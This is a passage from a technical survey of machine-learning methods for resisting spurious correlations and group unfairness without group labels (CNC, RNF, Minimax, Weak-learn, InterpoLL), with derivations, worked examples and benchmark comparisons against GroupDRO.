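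An older way to align features is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains the encoder to keep a second network from predicting an example's source. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by using either inferred backgrounds or inferred majority and minority membership as the source. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4% with backgrounds and 67.3% with majority and minority membership. DANN aligns the sources without regard to class. When most birds over water are waterbirds, making the two backgrounds indistinguishable also removes much of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

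CNC is slow on large datasets. Stage one took 3 hours on both CelebA and CivilComments, while stage two took 32 hours on CelebA and 38 on CivilComments. Stage two took only 1.8 hours on Waterbirds because the number of batches depends on how many examples the ERM model gets wrong.

### Group labels in tuning

CNC fits both models without group labels, but Zhang and colleagues used validation group labels for all model selection and tuning. They trained several ERM models with different regularization and kept the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy, that is, the one that relied most on the shortcut. They then used worst-group validation accuracy to choose between predictions and clusters, set the temperature, $\lambda$, learning rate and weight decay, and decide when to stop stage two.

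For this reason, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) lists CNC among the methods that need group labels for validation, and *NeuronTune* (2025) classes it as semi-supervised. CNC may depend heavily on these labels, since Liu and colleagues found that JTT and two similar methods did far worse on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA when tuned for average accuracy instead. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for CNC, so their finding that it closes 92% to 100% of the gap applies only when validation group labels are available.

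### A later version for medical images

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpurCon* that class and shortcut labels are not enough in medicine. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a tube or other device, which a classifier can use as a shortcut, but two X-rays of the same class can also differ in many other ways. SpurCon therefore gives the highest weight to pairs from the same patient and class in which only one image shows a device, and a quarter of that weight to pairs that share only the class. The method still needs some device labels. An expert labels a few images, and SpurCon labels the rest by their similarity to these.

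On the chest X-rays, SpurCon reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 50.8% for Contrastive Adapters, an earlier method that Nadir and colleagues consider the closest to their own. They did not test CNC. The comparison favors SpurCon because it used an image encoder pretrained on medical data, while Contrastive Adapters used a general one. A linear classifier on the medical features, with examples weighted in inverse proportion to the size of their inferred group, reached 71.0%. Most of SpurCon's advantage on these images could therefore come from the medical encoder and the group weights, and only about two points from the contrastive loss and the patient data.

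## RNF: retraining the classifier on averaged features

CNC trains a whole new network so that its encoder produces similar features for examples of the same class. Representation Neutralization for Fairness (RNF) keeps a trained encoder fixed and retrains only the classification head, the layers after the encoder. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues designed it in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) for classifiers that discriminate by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. The sensitive attribute serves as the shortcut feature.

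"Fairness via Representation Neutralization", the paper that introduced RNF, first examines the features that an ordinarily trained model computes on the Adult income dataset. In a two-dimensional plot of these features for 500 people, men and women fell mostly into separate areas, so the classification head could easily use gender to predict income. Removing gender information from the encoder is difficult and may remove useful information too, so RNF retrains only the head and tries to make it ignore gender. DFR, which requires group labels, also retrains only the end of a trained network.

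### Mixing features and predictions

RNF starts from a classifier trained by ERM, the teacher. It freezes the teacher's encoder $g$ and trains the head $c$ as follows:

1. Take an example $x_1$ and pick at random another example $x_2$ from the same batch, with the same class but a different sensitive attribute.
2. Compute their features, $z_1=g(x_1)$ and $z_2=g(x_2)$, and the teacher's predicted probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$.
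3. Average the features and average the probabilities.
4. Update the head so that its prediction for the averaged features moves closer to the averaged probability.

The loss is the squared error between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}=\Big(c\big(\tfrac{1}{2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{2}z_2\big)-\big(\tfrac{1}{2}p_1+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2\big)\Big)^2$$

Before averaging, RNF softens the teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by a temperature $T\ge 1$. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.95 at $T=1$, 0.82 at $T=2$ and 0.65 at $T=5$.

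RNF uses the true label to determine which examples can form a pair, but the target comes from the teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 for one example and 0.2 for the other, the target is the average, 0.4, and the head learns to favor the wrong class for that pair. RNF can therefore pass on some of the teacher's mistakes.

The squared error covers only the midpoint between two examples, whereas the finished model classifies ordinary, unaveraged features. RNF therefore adds a smoothness penalty on changes in the prediction along the line between them:

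$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{\lambda\in\{0.6,\,0.7,\,0.8,\,0.9\}}\Big|\,c\big(\lambda z_1+(1-\lambda)z_2\big)-c\big(\tfrac{1}{2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{2}z_2\big)\Big|$$

The complete loss is $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$, where the constant $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the features have one coordinate for the task, income, and one for the attribute, gender. A man with a high income has the features (1, 1), and a woman with a high income has (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which keeps the task information and contains nothing about gender. For low incomes, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (−1, 0).

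Suppose the teacher's logit for "high income" is the task coordinate plus twice the attribute coordinate. The logit is 3 for the man and −1 for the woman, so the teacher misclassifies the woman. At $T=2$, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.38, and the target is their average, 0.60. A linear head with weights $w_t$ for the task and $w_a$ for the attribute gives the averaged point a logit of $w_t$, so $w_t=0.4$ produces the target probability.

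The squared error doesn't constrain $w_a$, because the attribute coordinate of every averaged point is 0. With this error alone, a head that starts from the teacher's weights would keep $w_a=2$ and still misclassify the woman. The smoothness penalty removes the head's dependence on the attribute. With $w_t=0.4$ and $w_a=2$, the predictions at the four values of $\lambda$ differ from the midpoint's by 0.09, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.28, a total of 0.78. With $w_a=0$, they don't differ. The woman's logit is then 0.4, and the head classifies her correctly.

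Real encoders don't separate task and attribute so neatly, so averaging usually leaves some information about the attribute.

### Proxy labels from a deliberately biased model

Pairing requires the sensitive attribute of every training example. Where nobody has recorded it, RNF substitutes proxy labels, which it derives from a second model trained to be more biased than the teacher. This model minimizes the generalized cross-entropy (GCE),

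$$\text{GCE}(f(x),y)=\frac{1-f_y(x)^q}{q},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=f_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, CE is the ordinary cross-entropy and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, GCE becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, the factor $f_y^{\,q}$ gives more weight to examples the model already predicts well. At $q=0.6$, an example with a probability of 0.9 has 3.7 times the weight of one with 0.1, and at $q=0.2$ it has 1.6 times the weight. Minimax puts more weight on hard examples, but GCE puts more on easy ones, so the model comes to rely even more on the shortcut that makes them easy.

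A model biased in favor of men should be confident about men with high incomes and women with low ones, and less confident about the rest. RNF turns this into a rule, with a threshold $\gamma$ that separates high from low confidence:

| True label | Confidence in the true label | Proxy label |
|---|---|---|
| Desired (high income) | high | privileged group |
| Desired (high income) | low | unprivileged group |
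| Undesired (low income) | high | unprivileged group |
| Undesired (low income) | low | privileged group |

RNF only pairs examples of the same class, so it doesn't matter which group the rule labels as privileged. Each pair joins an example that is easy for the biased model with one that is hard for it. CNC selects its positives in much the same way, but uses predicted classes instead of confidence.

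The accuracy of the proxies depends on how much confidence differs between the groups. In Adult, the average probability of the correct label was 0.078 higher for men than for women among people with high incomes, and 0.113 higher for women among people with low incomes. On MEPS, a dataset about medical care, the corresponding differences between white and non-white people were 0.128 and 0.075. These differences are small compared with the likely spread of individual scores. For example, if the scores in each group followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the averages differed by 0.1, a threshold halfway between the averages would put only about 60% of people in the correct group.

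Du and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by comparing fairness and accuracy on validation data. Measuring fairness requires the true attribute of each validation example, so RNF trains without group labels but still needs them for tuning.

They also suggest extending RNF to attributes with more than two values by averaging the features of one example from each group. It is less clear how the proxies would work there, because a single confidence score only ranks examples from easy to hard and can't be used to distinguish two disadvantaged groups.

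### What wrong proxies do

If one of the two proxies in a pair is wrong, both examples have the same attribute. In the two-dimensional example, the pair could be two men at (1, 1). Their average is also (1, 1), so averaging removes none of the attribute, and the target is the teacher's own prediction for men, 0.82. The smoothness penalty is zero because the two points coincide. If all pairs were like this, for men and for women, the head would learn $w_t=0.5$ and $w_a=1$. These are half the teacher's weights, so every example would keep the class the teacher gave it.

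A wrong pair can also do harm. If the pair is two men at (2, 1) and (1, 1), only the task coordinate changes along the line between them, so the smoothness penalty lowers the head's weight on that coordinate.

If both proxies are wrong, however, the examples still have different attributes, so the pair works as intended. When the two groups are equally common within a class and each proxy is correct with probability $r$, the share of useful pairs is $r^2+(1-r)^2$. This is 82% for $r=0.9$ and 52% for $r=0.6$, compared with 50% for random proxies. But if the minority makes up only 5% of a class, random proxies give 9.5%, so good proxies matter much more for the very small groups in datasets like Waterbirds.

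### The original experiments

Du and colleagues tested RNF on two tables of personal data and on CelebA, with a different task from the blond-hair one.

| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | gender | 33,120 |
| MEPS | high use of medical care | white or non-white | 11,362 |
| CelebA | wavy hair | gender | 194,599 |

The RNF experiments used a three-layer network for Adult and MEPS, with the first layer as the encoder and the other two as the head. For CelebA, they used ResNet-18, an image network, with two layers as the head.

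They measured overall accuracy and two kinds of fairness. Demographic parity (DP) compares how often the model predicts the desired outcome, $\hat{y}=1$, for the unprivileged group ($a=0$) and the privileged group ($a=1$):

$$\text{DP}=\frac{P(\hat{y}=1\mid a=0)}{P(\hat{y}=1\mid a=1)}$$

The ideal value is 1. The equalized-odds difference, $\Delta\text{EO}$, has an ideal value of 0. It is the difference between the groups in the true positive rate plus the difference in the false positive rate:

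$$\Delta\text{EO}=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big[P(\hat{y}=1\mid a=0,y)-P(\hat{y}=1\mid a=1,y)\big]$$

The differences are signed, so they can cancel. If the unprivileged group has a true positive rate 20 points lower and a false positive rate 20 points higher, $\Delta\text{EO}$ is 0 even though the model treats the groups very differently.

The most detailed figures in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* are for MEPS:

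| Model on MEPS | Accuracy (%) | DP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| Biased model (GCE) | 86.0 | 0.839 | −0.249 |
| RNF, random proxies | 85.6 | 0.902 | −0.163 |
| RNF, proxies from an ordinary model | 84.2 | 0.936 | −0.128 |
| RNF, proxies from the biased model | 83.9 | 0.964 | −0.099 |

RNF with its standard proxies cuts $\Delta\text{EO}$ by about half and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. The GCE model is more biased than ERM, as intended, and its proxies give better fairness scores than proxies from an ordinary model.

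Random proxies achieve roughly 40% of the full improvement on both fairness measures and lower accuracy by only 0.6 points. Du and colleagues attribute this improvement to the randomly chosen pairs that have different attributes. All three versions of RNF used the same settings, including $\alpha$, but reached different accuracies. Random proxies with a higher $\alpha$ might have come closer to the standard version, so the table probably overstates how much the biased model contributes. The biased model's proxies also pair examples with very different predictions, which strengthens the smoothness penalty whether or not the attributes differ.

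Du and colleagues tested directly what labels add by comparing RNF with a version that uses the true attributes of all training examples. They did this over a range of $\alpha$, averaging ten runs for each setting. True attributes improved the results by 10% on average across the three datasets and both fairness measures. The advantage is modest, given how rough the proxies seem to be, and fits the finding that even random proxies help. Because the 10% is an average, the difference could still be large on one dataset or measure.

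They also compared RNF with two methods that need the true attributes. Adversarial training, which trains the encoder to prevent a second network from predicting the attribute, achieved similar fairness to RNF with proxies but lost more accuracy and was unstable on images. Adding $\Delta\text{EO}$ to the training loss reduced $\Delta\text{EO}$ about as much as RNF with true attributes did, but improved DP less.

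RNF combined well with two other training methods. On MEPS, replacing the ordinary encoder with one trained with the $\Delta\text{EO}$ loss brought $\Delta\text{EO}$ to −0.049 at 83.4% accuracy, and an adversarially trained encoder brought it to −0.085 at 82.6%. Both combinations use true attributes to train the encoder, so they no longer work without attribute labels.

Retraining only the last layer gave better fairness scores than retraining two layers. On MEPS, $\Delta\text{EO}$ went from −0.099 to −0.076 with almost no change in accuracy. On CelebA, it went from −0.290 to −0.052 and DP rose from 0.836 to 0.966, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. The CelebA accuracies are low for a two-class task, since always predicting the more common class would score at least 50%.

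To check whether the head had changed, Du and colleagues fitted one linear model to predict gender from the Adult features and another to approximate the head's predictions. The cosine similarity between the "male" and "high income" directions fell from 0.272 under ERM to as little as 0.075 under RNF. The retrained head therefore relies much less on gender, although the encoder's features still contain that information.

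### Equalizing groups and raising the worst one

GroupDRO tries to lower the loss of the worst group. RNF tries to make predictions similar across groups, and a model can achieve this without helping the worst group at all. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women with high and low incomes:

| Accuracy (%) | Men, high | Men, low | Women, high | Women, low | DP | ΔEO | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
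| Original model | 90 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 70 |
| Model A | 65 | 75 | 65 | 75 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| Model B | 80 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 80 |

Models A and B both have perfect fairness scores. Model B raises the worst group's accuracy by ten points, while Model A lowers the accuracy of every group, including women with high incomes, the group that most needed help. Overall accuracy also differs between the two models here. It is 70% for Model A and 82.5% for Model B, the same as for the original model. However, overall accuracy is less informative when the worst group is small.

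*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a loss for the better-off groups "leveling down". It happens when developers enforce equality on some measure and the easiest way to reach it is to make those groups worse off.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA and averaged the results over 13 prediction tasks. The existing methods narrowed the differences between groups but lowered accuracy for both the best and worst groups. These methods included Fair Mixup, which Du and colleagues consider the closest method to RNF, but not RNF itself.

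They explain the result much as Sagawa and colleagues explained GroupDRO's failure on CelebA. A large network fits its training data almost perfectly, so a fairness constraint has nothing to correct. Differences between groups on new data come from how well the model generalizes to each group. Random and constant classifiers also satisfy equalized odds, so any change that makes the model worse overall can improve the fairness score. This explanation fits RNF's results on CelebA better than those on MEPS, where the small network reaches only about 86% accuracy on test data and probably doesn't fit its training data perfectly.

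Zietlow and colleagues also tried to raise the worst group's accuracy directly. They used a generative network to blend existing face images with the same label into new ones, and added images for whichever group did worst on held-out data. The gap in the table is the absolute difference in true positive rate between men and women, averaged over 32 tasks.

| Groups and training images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
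|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10,000: ordinary training | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| Gender, 10,000: added images | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Gender and class, 160,000: ordinary training | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Gender and class, 160,000: added images | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

When Zietlow and colleagues defined groups by gender alone, worst-group accuracy rose very slightly while the gap between groups widened. When they defined groups by gender and class, as GroupDRO does, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points and the gap almost halved. They therefore recommend judging a model by its worst-group accuracy instead of the gap.

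The theorem that Du and colleagues prove for RNF also concerns the difference. Under its assumptions,

$$\big|\mathcal{L}_{a=0}-\mathcal{L}_{a=1}\big|\ \le\ \epsilon_p\,(\lambda_z\,\epsilon_c+\epsilon_L)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{a=0}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{a=1}$ are the average losses of the two groups. The constants are upper limits: $\epsilon_p$ on the difference between the teacher's predictions for two paired examples, $\epsilon_L$ on the loss, $\epsilon_c$ on the gradient that remains at the averaged points after training, and $\lambda_z$ on the distance between two examples' features relative to the difference in their predictions.

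The bound is weakest when the teacher is most biased, because $\epsilon_p$ is then large. In the two-dimensional example it is 0.44, so even a perfectly trained head, with $\epsilon_c=0$, could leave a gap of 44% of the largest possible loss. The losses also measure agreement with the teacher's probabilities rather than the true labels. The condition on $\lambda_z$ implies that two examples with the same prediction have identical features, which is unrealistic for a neural network.

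Du and colleagues report overall accuracy, DP and $\Delta\text{EO}$ but not worst-group accuracy, so their results can't be used to calculate what share of the gap RNF closes. Korakakis and colleagues later measured accuracy on minority examples in language tasks. RNF beat ERM but had the lowest average of the four label-free methods.

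## The four methods against group-labelled methods on language tasks

The papers that introduced these four methods used different data and measures, and only the CNC paper included GroupDRO. Korakakis and colleagues ran all four methods and GroupDRO on the same language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six English datasets, trained each model with five random seeds and reported mean accuracy. Their comparison is the most direct evidence on whether label-free training can match group-labelled training on language tasks. One reason for caution is that they ran every baseline themselves, in a paper that introduced their own method, InterpoLL.

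### Competing methods and new datasets

The comparison includes five methods that use more information about the minority. GroupDRO trains on the worst-group loss. PoE is the known-shortcut product-of-experts method from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. JTT gives extra weight to the examples that an ERM model gets wrong, and needs group labels only for tuning. DFR retrains the last layer of an ERM model on data with equal numbers from each group. Conf-reg (confidence regularization), a known-shortcut method from *Mind the Trade-off*, makes the model less confident on examples the shortcut predicts well.

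Conf-reg begins with a teacher trained by ERM and an auxiliary model that sees only the shortcut. For each example, it flattens the teacher's probabilities $p_j$ according to the probability $\beta$ that the auxiliary gives to the correct label:

$$\tilde p_j=\frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A new model then learns to reproduce $\tilde p$. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The target for that class is then 0.93 when $\beta=0.1$ and 0.57 when $\beta=0.9$. Even the flattened target favors the correct class, so the model still learns from majority examples. This may be why Conf-reg loses less in-distribution accuracy than PoE in the results below.

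Three of the six datasets are MNLI, FEVER and QQP, with HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS as the matching tests. The fourth is CivilComments. The fifth, FDCL18, is a collection of tweets labeled for abusive language. Korakakis and colleagues measure accuracy on its minority groups but don't describe them. The sixth, Amazon-WILDS, contains product reviews, and the task is to predict each review's star rating. Its groups are the individual reviewers, and the measure is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so nine out of ten reviewers get better predictions.

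They also used GLUE-X, which has no group labels. It tests models on data from sources they weren't trained on. For example, a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews is tested on Yelp and Amazon reviews.

### Accuracy where the shortcut fails

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five seeds. The last two columns are averages over the three tasks.

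| Method | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS | Average, out-of-distribution | Average, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 1.6 | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 50.7 | 87.8 |
| GroupDRO | 72.5 ± 0.6 | 64.1 ± 0.5 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 63.2 | 87.1 |
| PoE | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 61.9 ± 1.8 | 51.3 ± 1.3 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| Conf-reg | 71.9 ± 1.8 | 62.4 ± 1.9 | 52.7 ± 1.5 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| JTT | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 62.3 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 0.6 | 62.2 | 86.8 |
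| DFR | 72.3 ± 0.9 | 62.7 ± 0.7 | 53.5 ± 1.3 | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Minimax | 72.4 ± 0.6 | 62.6 ± 0.5 | 53.8 ± 1.6 | 62.9 | 85.6 |
| Weak-learn | 71.8 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.1 | 62.4 | 85.9 |
| CNC | 72.4 ± 1.1 | 62.8 ± 1.5 | 53.5 ± 1.2 | 62.9 | 85.6 |
| RNF | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 61.4 ± 1.4 | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 61.2 | 85.4 |
| InterpoLL | 75.6 ± 0.7 | 68.7 ± 0.8 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 67.1 | 87.4 |

In Korakakis and colleagues' out-of-distribution results, the five methods with prior information average 62.3%, and so do Minimax, Weak-learn, CNC and RNF as a group. These figures don't support the paper's statement that methods without prior information, except InterpoLL, generally perform worse. The two groups do differ in the last column of the results table, where the five average 86.9% and the four average 85.6%.

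GroupDRO is the best of the five and the reference for the share of the gap closed. GroupDRO gains 12.5 points on average. Minimax gains 12.2, so it closes 98% of the gap. The shares for each test are as follows:

| Share of the gap closed (%) | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS | From average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 99 | 82 | 105 | 98 |
| CNC | 99 | 84 | 103 | 98 |
| Weak-learn | 93 | 76 | 102 | 94 |
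| RNF | 74 | 67 | 96 | 84 |

The last column combines results that vary by test. All four methods trail GroupDRO on FEVER-Symmetric, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and all but RNF beat it on PAWS. PAWS contributes about half of the total gap, because GroupDRO gains 19.1 points there, compared with 10.1 on HANS and 8.2 on FEVER-Symmetric. Without PAWS, the shares are 91% for Minimax, 92% for CNC, 85% for Weak-learn and 71% for RNF.

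This matters because PAWS is the least reliable of the three tests. A model that labelled every pair a non-paraphrase would score 68.7%, higher than any method in the table, and Korakakis and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

The shares also depend on the groups that GroupDRO received, which the paper does not specify for these three tasks. Groups based on negation, like those Sagawa and colleagues used for MNLI, would improve results little on HANS, which tests word overlap. GroupDRO's gain of 10.1 points suggests that its groups reflected word overlap. Different groups might still have given a higher or lower reference score.

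### Which differences are larger than chance?

Korakakis and colleagues test for statistical significance only against ERM, not against GroupDRO. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough t-test of the twelve differences between GroupDRO and the four methods on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. With five runs each, GroupDRO is significantly better at the 5% level than RNF on HANS, and than Minimax, Weak-learn and RNF on FEVER-Symmetric. The other eight differences, including every lead over GroupDRO on PAWS, could be due to chance.

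On FEVER-Symmetric, CNC's deficit of 1.3 points is not significant but Minimax's deficit of 1.5 points is, because CNC's results vary three times as much between seeds. With so few runs, a lack of significance is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

The choice of test examples also adds error, on top of the variation between seeds. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, list 30,000 pairs for HANS but only 712 for FEVER-Symmetric and 677 for PAWS. If the 2025 comparison used sets of the same size, Minimax's deficit on FEVER-Symmetric is about 11 pairs and its lead on PAWS about 6. An accuracy near 60% on 700 pairs has a standard error of almost two points. All methods are tested on the same pairs, so part of this error cancels out in a comparison, but a difference of a point or so on these two sets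 is still weak evidence that one method is better.

Results are less favorable on stress tests, which probe further weaknesses of the models. ERM averages 63.1% and GroupDRO 64.7%, while Minimax reaches 64.3%, Weak-learn 64.0%, CNC 63.7% and RNF 63.5%. The four methods therefore close between about 30% and 75% of the very small gap between ERM and GroupDRO. All four score slightly below ERM on the MNLI stress test. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

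### What the gains cost

GroupDRO's clearest advantage is on in-distribution data, where it loses an average of 0.7 points of accuracy relative to ERM, while the four label-free methods lose 1.9 to 2.4. The loss is largest on FEVER, where ERM scores 88.4%, GroupDRO 87.5% and the four between 84.7% and 85.6%. GroupDRO is therefore better than the four on both kinds of test data for FEVER.

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* why to expect some loss. A shortcut is a valid feature on data like the training data, so a model that stops using it loses useful information. This also applies to GroupDRO, so it doesn't explain why the four methods lose about three times as much. A plausible reason is that they have to guess which examples belong to the minority. When Weak-learn reduces the influence of an example that BERT-base would have handled properly, or Minimax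 raises the weight of a mislabeled one, the model loses ordinary accuracy and gains nothing on the minority.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. Suppose a fraction $f$ of new examples resembles the out-of-distribution test sets and the rest resembles the training data. A method that gains $G$ points on the former and loses $L$ on the latter beats ERM overall when

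$$fG>(1-f)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad f>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

The threshold is about 5% for GroupDRO (with $L=0.7$ and $G=12.5$), 14% for Weak-learn, 16% for Minimax and CNC, and 19% for RNF. ERM is therefore the better choice for a developer who cares only about average accuracy, unless the shortcut fails fairly often. A developer who needs the model to work for the minority may accept the loss at any value of $f$.

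Training time is another cost. Korakakis and colleagues measured it on MNLI:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| ERM | 4 |
| DFR | 4 |
| Minimax | 5 |
| RNF | 5 |
| InterpoLL | 5 |
| PoE | 6 |
| Weak-learn | 6 |
| Conf-reg | 7 |
| JTT | 8 |
| CNC | 39 |

The comparison gives no training time for GroupDRO, but Sagawa and colleagues found it less than 5% slower than ERM. CNC takes almost ten times as long as ERM and does no better than Minimax on the three tasks, so there is little reason to use it for these tasks. The other three label-free methods add one or two hours to ERM's training time. The number of settings a developer has to try may matter more than the length of one run.

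### Toxic comments and abusive tweets

The next table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the minority groups for FDCL18 and CivilComments, and accuracy at the 10th percentile for Amazon-WILDS.

| Accuracy (%) | FDCL18, average | FDCL18, minority | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority | Amazon-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.3 | 35.6 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| GroupDRO | 76.2 | 57.3 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 53.3 |
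| PoE | 69.5 | 53.1 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 52.9 |
| Conf-reg | 76.3 | 55.9 | 84.2 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| JTT | 76.1 | 55.6 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 52.9 |
| DFR | 76.3 | 56.9 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Minimax | 75.9 | 56.8 | 83.2 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Weak-learn | 71.6 | 56.5 | 83.1 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| CNC | 75.6 | 56.7 | 83.5 | 70.1 | 53.4 |
| RNF | 72.3 | 54.9 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 52.9 |
| InterpoLL | 78.8 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 55.2 |

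FDCL18 has the largest gap between ERM and GroupDRO on the minority groups, at 21.7 points. Minimax closes 98% of it, CNC 97%, Weak-learn 96% and RNF 89%. GroupDRO's own results vary by 3.4 points between seeds, so none of the four is clearly behind it. In average accuracy, Minimax and CNC are within a point of GroupDRO, but Weak-learn and RNF are about four points below it and almost ten below ERM.

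The order changes on CivilComments, where CNC closes 110% of the gap, Minimax 82%, Weak-learn 73% and RNF 60%. The gap is only 6.0 points, so each point of accuracy moves the share by 17 percentage points, and CNC's lead over GroupDRO is well within the variation between seeds. Weak-learn and RNF trail GroupDRO by more than chance would explain. All four methods have slightly higher average accuracy than GroupDRO here, so the extra loss of average accuracy seen on the three language inference tasks does not occur on every task. As with the original CNC results, class balancing alone may explain much of the gain.

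### Where there is little to match

On Amazon-WILDS, GroupDRO scores 53.3%, half a point below ERM, and the four label-free methods score between 52.4% and 53.4%. Because GroupDRO doesn't improve on ERM, there is no gap to close and the share is meaningless. The formula gives CNC a share of 80%, for example, because CNC scores 0.4 points below ERM and GroupDRO scores 0.5 points below it.

The likely reason is that reviewers differ in how they use the star scale and how they write, rather than in one simple feature that predicts the stars in training and fails at test time. Knowing who wrote each training review also helps little when other people wrote the test reviews. Matching GroupDRO is therefore informative only where GroupDRO beats ERM.

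GLUE-X has no group labels, so GroupDRO cannot be run on it to provide a reference score. Over its six tasks, ERM averages 69.3%, Minimax 69.9%, Weak-learn 69.5% and RNF 69.4%. Korakakis and colleagues did not include CNC. The largest gain on any task is 1.5 points, for Minimax trained on MNLI. On RTE, a small inference dataset, all three methods score below ERM, RNF by 1.7 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for these results, so the average gains of 0.1 to 0.6 points may be noise.

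The label-free methods gain much less here than in the first table. They gain between 5 and 20 points on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, which each target a shortcut that researchers had already found in the training data. They gain almost nothing on GLUE-X, which changes the source of the data without targeting a shortcut. Reducing reliance on shortcuts evidently helps only a little with other changes in the data, which agrees with the small gains that Korakakis and Vlachos found for Minimax on most of their other test sets.

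### InterpoLL

InterpoLL (Interpolated Learning) is also label-free. It mixes the features of minority examples into those of majority examples during training:

1. Train TinyBERT by ERM. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, pick at random a minority example $x_j$ of the same class.
3. Draw a mixing ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 and combine the features of the two:

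$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

4. Train the encoder and the classifier together on $z_i$ with the original label. Minority examples keep their own features.

The finished model classifies new inputs without any mixing. Unlike RNF, InterpoLL also trains the encoder and uses the true labels as targets.

In the two-dimensional example from the section on RNF, the majority example has the features (1, 1), where the first coordinate is for the task and the second for the shortcut, and the minority example has (1, −1). Mixing them gives $(1,\,1-2\lambda)$. The task coordinate is unchanged, while the shortcut coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, so the shortcut becomes a weaker predictor but never favours the wrong label. If $\lambda$ could go up to 1, the shortcut coordinate would average 0 and half the mixtures would be closer to the minority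 example than to the majority one. Korakakis and colleagues tried this range and two others, and all of them lowered accuracy considerably.

Mixing also gives minority examples much more influence. In a batch of 95 majority and 5 minority examples, minority features make up on average a quarter of each majority example after mixing. The minority then supplies about 29% of all the features the classifier receives, instead of 5%. Minimax has a similar effect by weighting examples, but it doesn't change their features.

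InterpoLL averages 67.1% on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, 3.9 points above GroupDRO, and closes 131% of the gap. It is also the only method in the main comparison that beats ERM on Amazon-WILDS, and gains 3.1 points on GLUE-X. Korakakis and colleagues write in the abstract that it achieves its gains "without compromising accuracy on majority examples". This slightly overstates the result, because InterpoLL loses 0.4 points on the three in-distribution tests and 2.5 points of average accuracy on FDCL18.

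Replacing TinyBERT as the auxiliary model with larger, undertrained or strongly regularized models left accuracy on HANS between 74.8% and 75.2%, compared with 75.6% for the standard version. Using the main model's own errors after two epochs to identify the minority, with no auxiliary model, gave 75.3%. Mixing in examples from other classes lowered accuracy, as did mixing majority features into minority examples.

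The choice of which examples to combine matters more. Mixup, an older method that combines random pairs of examples and their labels, scored 69.3% on HANS. LISA, which uses group labels to choose the pairs, scored 72.2%.

The mixup result is also bad news for RNF, although the paper does not make this comparison:

| Accuracy (%) | HANS | CivilComments, minority | Amazon-WILDS | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
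| ERM | 62.4 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| mixup | 69.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 69.4 |
| RNF | 69.9 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 69.4 |

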